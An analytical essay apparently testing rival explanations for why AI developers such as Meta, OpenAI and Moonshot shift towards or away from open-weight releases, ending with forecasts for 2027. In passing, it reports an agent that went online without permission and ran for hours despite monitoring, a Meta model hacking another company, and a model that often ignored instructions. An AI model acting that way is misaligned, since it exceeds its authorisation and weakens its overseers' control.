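| Government | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Business model | 10 | 7 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 7 | −2 |
| Threat | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | −1 | 7 | 5 |
| Every shift is towards openness | 10 | 7 | 1 | 3 | | | 0 |

Founders' beliefs score highest, but only if OpenAI's 2018 charter counts as its founders' view. Using the 2015 announcement instead changes all five contested marks and lowers the score to 4, behind competitive position. Four of the other points come from Meta, where the rule relies on the views of LeCun, who founded the laboratory but never ran the company.

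Competitive position changes least of the factors. It also passed something close to a real test, because it fits five of the six shifts it addresses that came after Habibi's paper, all except Moonshot's.

A developer's business model predicts changes of course no better than guessing that every shift is towards openness, and it does worse than that guess if Meta is excluded. It correctly predicts four shifts away from openness that the guess misses, but it fails for DeepSeek, Moonshot and, recently, Mistral, which sell access to models they also give away.

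The threat rule improves most when Meta is excluded, rising from joint last to third, because all three cases it gets wrong are Meta's. It is also right about the three cases in which a closed developer added protections or limited what it sold (rows 10, 14 and 17). The competitive position rule doesn't cover any of those, and the business model rule gets two of them wrong. The threat rule explains little about who releases weights.

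### Meta closes, then reopens

Meta's closure in April 2026 appears to fit both the business and position rules. Muse Spark beat the best open models, and four months earlier Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) had reported that Meta might launch a closed model, codenamed Avocado, and sell access to it. But leaders of Meta's new AI laboratory had already talked in early July 2025 about abandoning Behemoth, the company's most powerful open model, and building a closed one, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025).

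| Possible cause | Date | Compared with the July 2025 talks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 disappoints | April 2025 | Three months before |
| Wang takes charge of Meta's AI work | June 2025 | About a month before |
| Zuckerberg warns about the safety of open releases | 30 July 2025 | Three weeks after |
| Press reports a plan to sell access | 10 December 2025 | Five months after |
| Muse Spark beats the best open models | April 2026 | Nine months after |

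Only the first two causes came before the talks, and neither supports the position rule. Meta was discussing closure when it had just fallen behind, which is when a company should open up under that rule. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* adds that Behemoth had underperformed in internal tests. Bloomberg's sources, relayed in The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, said the open approach lost support inside Meta after Llama 4's poor showing. Meta may have concluded that outside help was not improving its models enough to justify giving them away. It still valued other companies' openness, since the same sources said the Avocado team was training with Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen.

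The dates show only that neither a plan to charge customers nor a worry about safety was public first. Either could have existed earlier in private.

The August reopening was less of a reversal than it looked. Two days before the closed launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to eventually release open versions of its new models, after checking that they added no new kind of risk, while keeping some of the largest models proprietary. Summer events, such as Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, 25 days before Zuckerberg's promise, can therefore explain the timing of the reopening but not the basic decision.

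The timing of the reopening is the opposite of what the threat rule predicts. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg's essay announcing the reopening came days after a Meta model hacked another company.

Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks and released the weights 66 days later, on 15 October. Three days before the release, on Monday 12 October, it launched Muse Wonder, its closed frontier model (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). The third-quarter results can give the impression that Muse Wonder was out by the end of September. NDTV Profit's *Meta AI* gives prices of up to $200 a month. No other shift fits the business rule so closely in time, though Meta made the promise before it had Muse Wonder to sell.

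### OpenAI's gpt-oss

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Altman made his remark about the wrong side of history 11 days later, on 31 January, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). His full answer, which Willison (2025) reproduced, was more hesitant than that phrase. He said that OpenAI was discussing a release of weights, that not everyone there agreed with him and that it was "not our current highest priority". Two months later he announced an open model, which OpenAI released on 5 August, 197 days after R1.

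OpenAI might have begun those discussions before R1, because 11 days is a short time to start debating whether to abandon a six-year policy and then mention the debate in public. But by the end of March, OpenAI had gone from treating an open model as a low priority to promising one. The arrival of a strong free rival is the only candidate cause that fits the timing, since official American support and July's safety tests both came after the promise. Evidence of an internal plan for an open model from 2024 would undermine this account, but none has surfaced.

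Altman's answer also shows a problem with the beliefs explanation. He personally favoured openness and his colleagues were divided, so "the founders' beliefs" can refer to several positions inside one company.

### OpenAI tightens in 2026

The July hack of Hugging Face and the August warning about Astra's abilities both came before OpenAI restricted the model on 1 September 2026, so their timing meets the threat rule's requirement.

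OpenAI tightened again within weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, an agent went online without permission on 20 September and ran for about two and a half hours, even though monitoring had caught it quickly. OpenAI announced a partial halt to training on 25 September and dropped the planned GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September.

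OpenAI scrapped the Astra upgrade despite commercial pressure to sell a better model. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in second-quarter revenue, $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion, while OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. Altman also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing safety.

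OpenAI may have given up less than it seems by dropping the upgrade. The next day it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said nearly matched Astra at a fifth of the price. The dropped model also often ignored instructions, and businesses would not pay much for an agent like that. Even so, the dates fit the threat rule better here than in the other two cases.

### Direction and timing

The direction of a shift is much easier to explain than its date. A founder's belief can predict that a company will lean towards openness for a decade, but it cannot explain why the company acted in one August rather than another.

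A rule passes the timing test for a shift if its supposed cause changed in the six months before the first report of the decision, or at the same moment. The threat rule passes for four shifts (1, 10, 14 and 17), the business model rule for two (2 and 7), the competitive position rule for two (1 and 12) and the government rule for one (13). In shift 13, European relief for open models began to apply four months before Mistral released Large 3. The founders' beliefs rule passes for none, because it treats those beliefs as fixed in advance.

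If shifts were dated by their launch instead, Meta's closure and its October release would count for both the business model and competitive position. Each of those explanations would then match four shifts, the same number as threat, and all three would appear to explain timing equally well.

The simplest alternative is that nothing ever changes. This rule is wrong about all eighteen shifts, but counting only shifts is unfair to it, because developers usually stay put. Counting each developer in half-year periods, starting with OpenAI in early 2019 and with the other eight in 2023, gives 75 periods. Only 21 contain a shift, so "nothing changes" is right in 54 of them, or 72%. A rule that sometimes predicts a shift is right in

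54 + correct alarms − false alarms

periods, and it beats the naive rule only if more than half of its alarms are correct.

Competitive position has at least three false alarms, because Anthropic once and Alibaba twice launched a closed model that scored slightly below the best open one and did not release its weights. By launch date, the rule has four correct alarms and is right in at most 55 periods. By the date of first report, it is right in at most 53, fewer than the 54 from assuming that nothing changes. Threat has at least two false alarms, since neither Google's early-warning result of August 2025 nor Anthropic's breaches of July 2026 led to a numbered shift, so it is right in at most 56 periods. Founders' beliefs raise no alarms, so they are right in 54. The business model cannot be scored this way, because outsiders don't know when a company's plans to charge changed.

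These explanations help a little in making sense of past shifts, but so far they would hardly have helped anyone forecast one.

### How a rule can score well without being right

All five rules predicted Meta's October release, so it adds one point to every score and does not help identify the cause. Only one row in the table, Moonshot's releases, was correctly predicted by a single rule. That rule is based on Chinese policy, which had favoured open source since 2017 but for years did not change what Moonshot did. When several factors push the same way, a rule may score highly even if its factor merely accompanied the real cause.

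Companies also explain decisions after making them. Zuckerberg's August essay gave the balance of power and American leadership as reasons for open models, but the plan to open versions of Muse was already at least four months old. His safety warning of July 2025 likewise followed his laboratory's talks about closing its models. Statements made before a decision deserve more weight, though they can also mislead. During those talks, a Meta spokesperson said the company's position on open source was "unchanged".

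A supporter can also defend a loosely worded rule by changing its terms from case to case. The competitive position rule compares a model with the best open one. An equally natural version compares it with the best closed one and predicts that a company will open a model that trails the leader. That version scores 11 (13 predicted, 2 contradicted), which would put it at the top of the table. But it also wrongly predicts that Anthropic would publish Claude's weights every time a rival overtook it. A list of shifts cannot show this error because it leaves out the times when a company did not change course.

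The two versions make opposite predictions for six shifts, where a model was ahead of the open field but behind the closed leader. Picking whichever version fits each case would give the right prediction for all fifteen addressed shifts, but it would also have done so for those six if every developer had done the opposite.

### Predictions for 2027

Testing the rules on future shifts avoids most of these problems. The table lists six possible events for which the rules give different predictions, with a deadline for each. A dash means the rule gives no prediction.

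| Event | Deadline | Business | Position | Beliefs | Government | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta releases Muse Wonder's weights before it sells a stronger model | 30 June 2027 | No | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| OpenAI releases a new open-weight language model | 30 June 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Moonshot launches a new best model and withholds its weights for at least three months | 31 December 2027 | Yes | Yes | – | No | – |
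| Mistral does the same with its next flagship | 31 December 2027 | Yes | No | No | No | – |
| Anthropic releases the weights of a 2023 Claude model | 31 December 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Meta reserves its best model's hacking abilities for selected customers | 31 December 2027 | No | – | No | – | Yes |

These answers assume that today's conditions hold. The answer for Moonshot under the government rule would become Yes if Beijing refused it a licence, and the answer for Mistral under the position rule would change if Mistral passed the best open models. The first row may be settled soon, because Zuckerberg said in October that Meta was already working on its next model. In August he had also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, so if they refused, that would be a new kind of evidence for the threat explanation.

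The naive rule predicts No on all six questions and will probably be right about most of them. OpenAI listed no open-weight model among its main releases between late September and early November 2026. If Anthropic released the weights of an old Claude model, the beliefs rule would fail for the developer it has so far explained best. If the deadline passes without a release, the business, position and government rules each lose a point.
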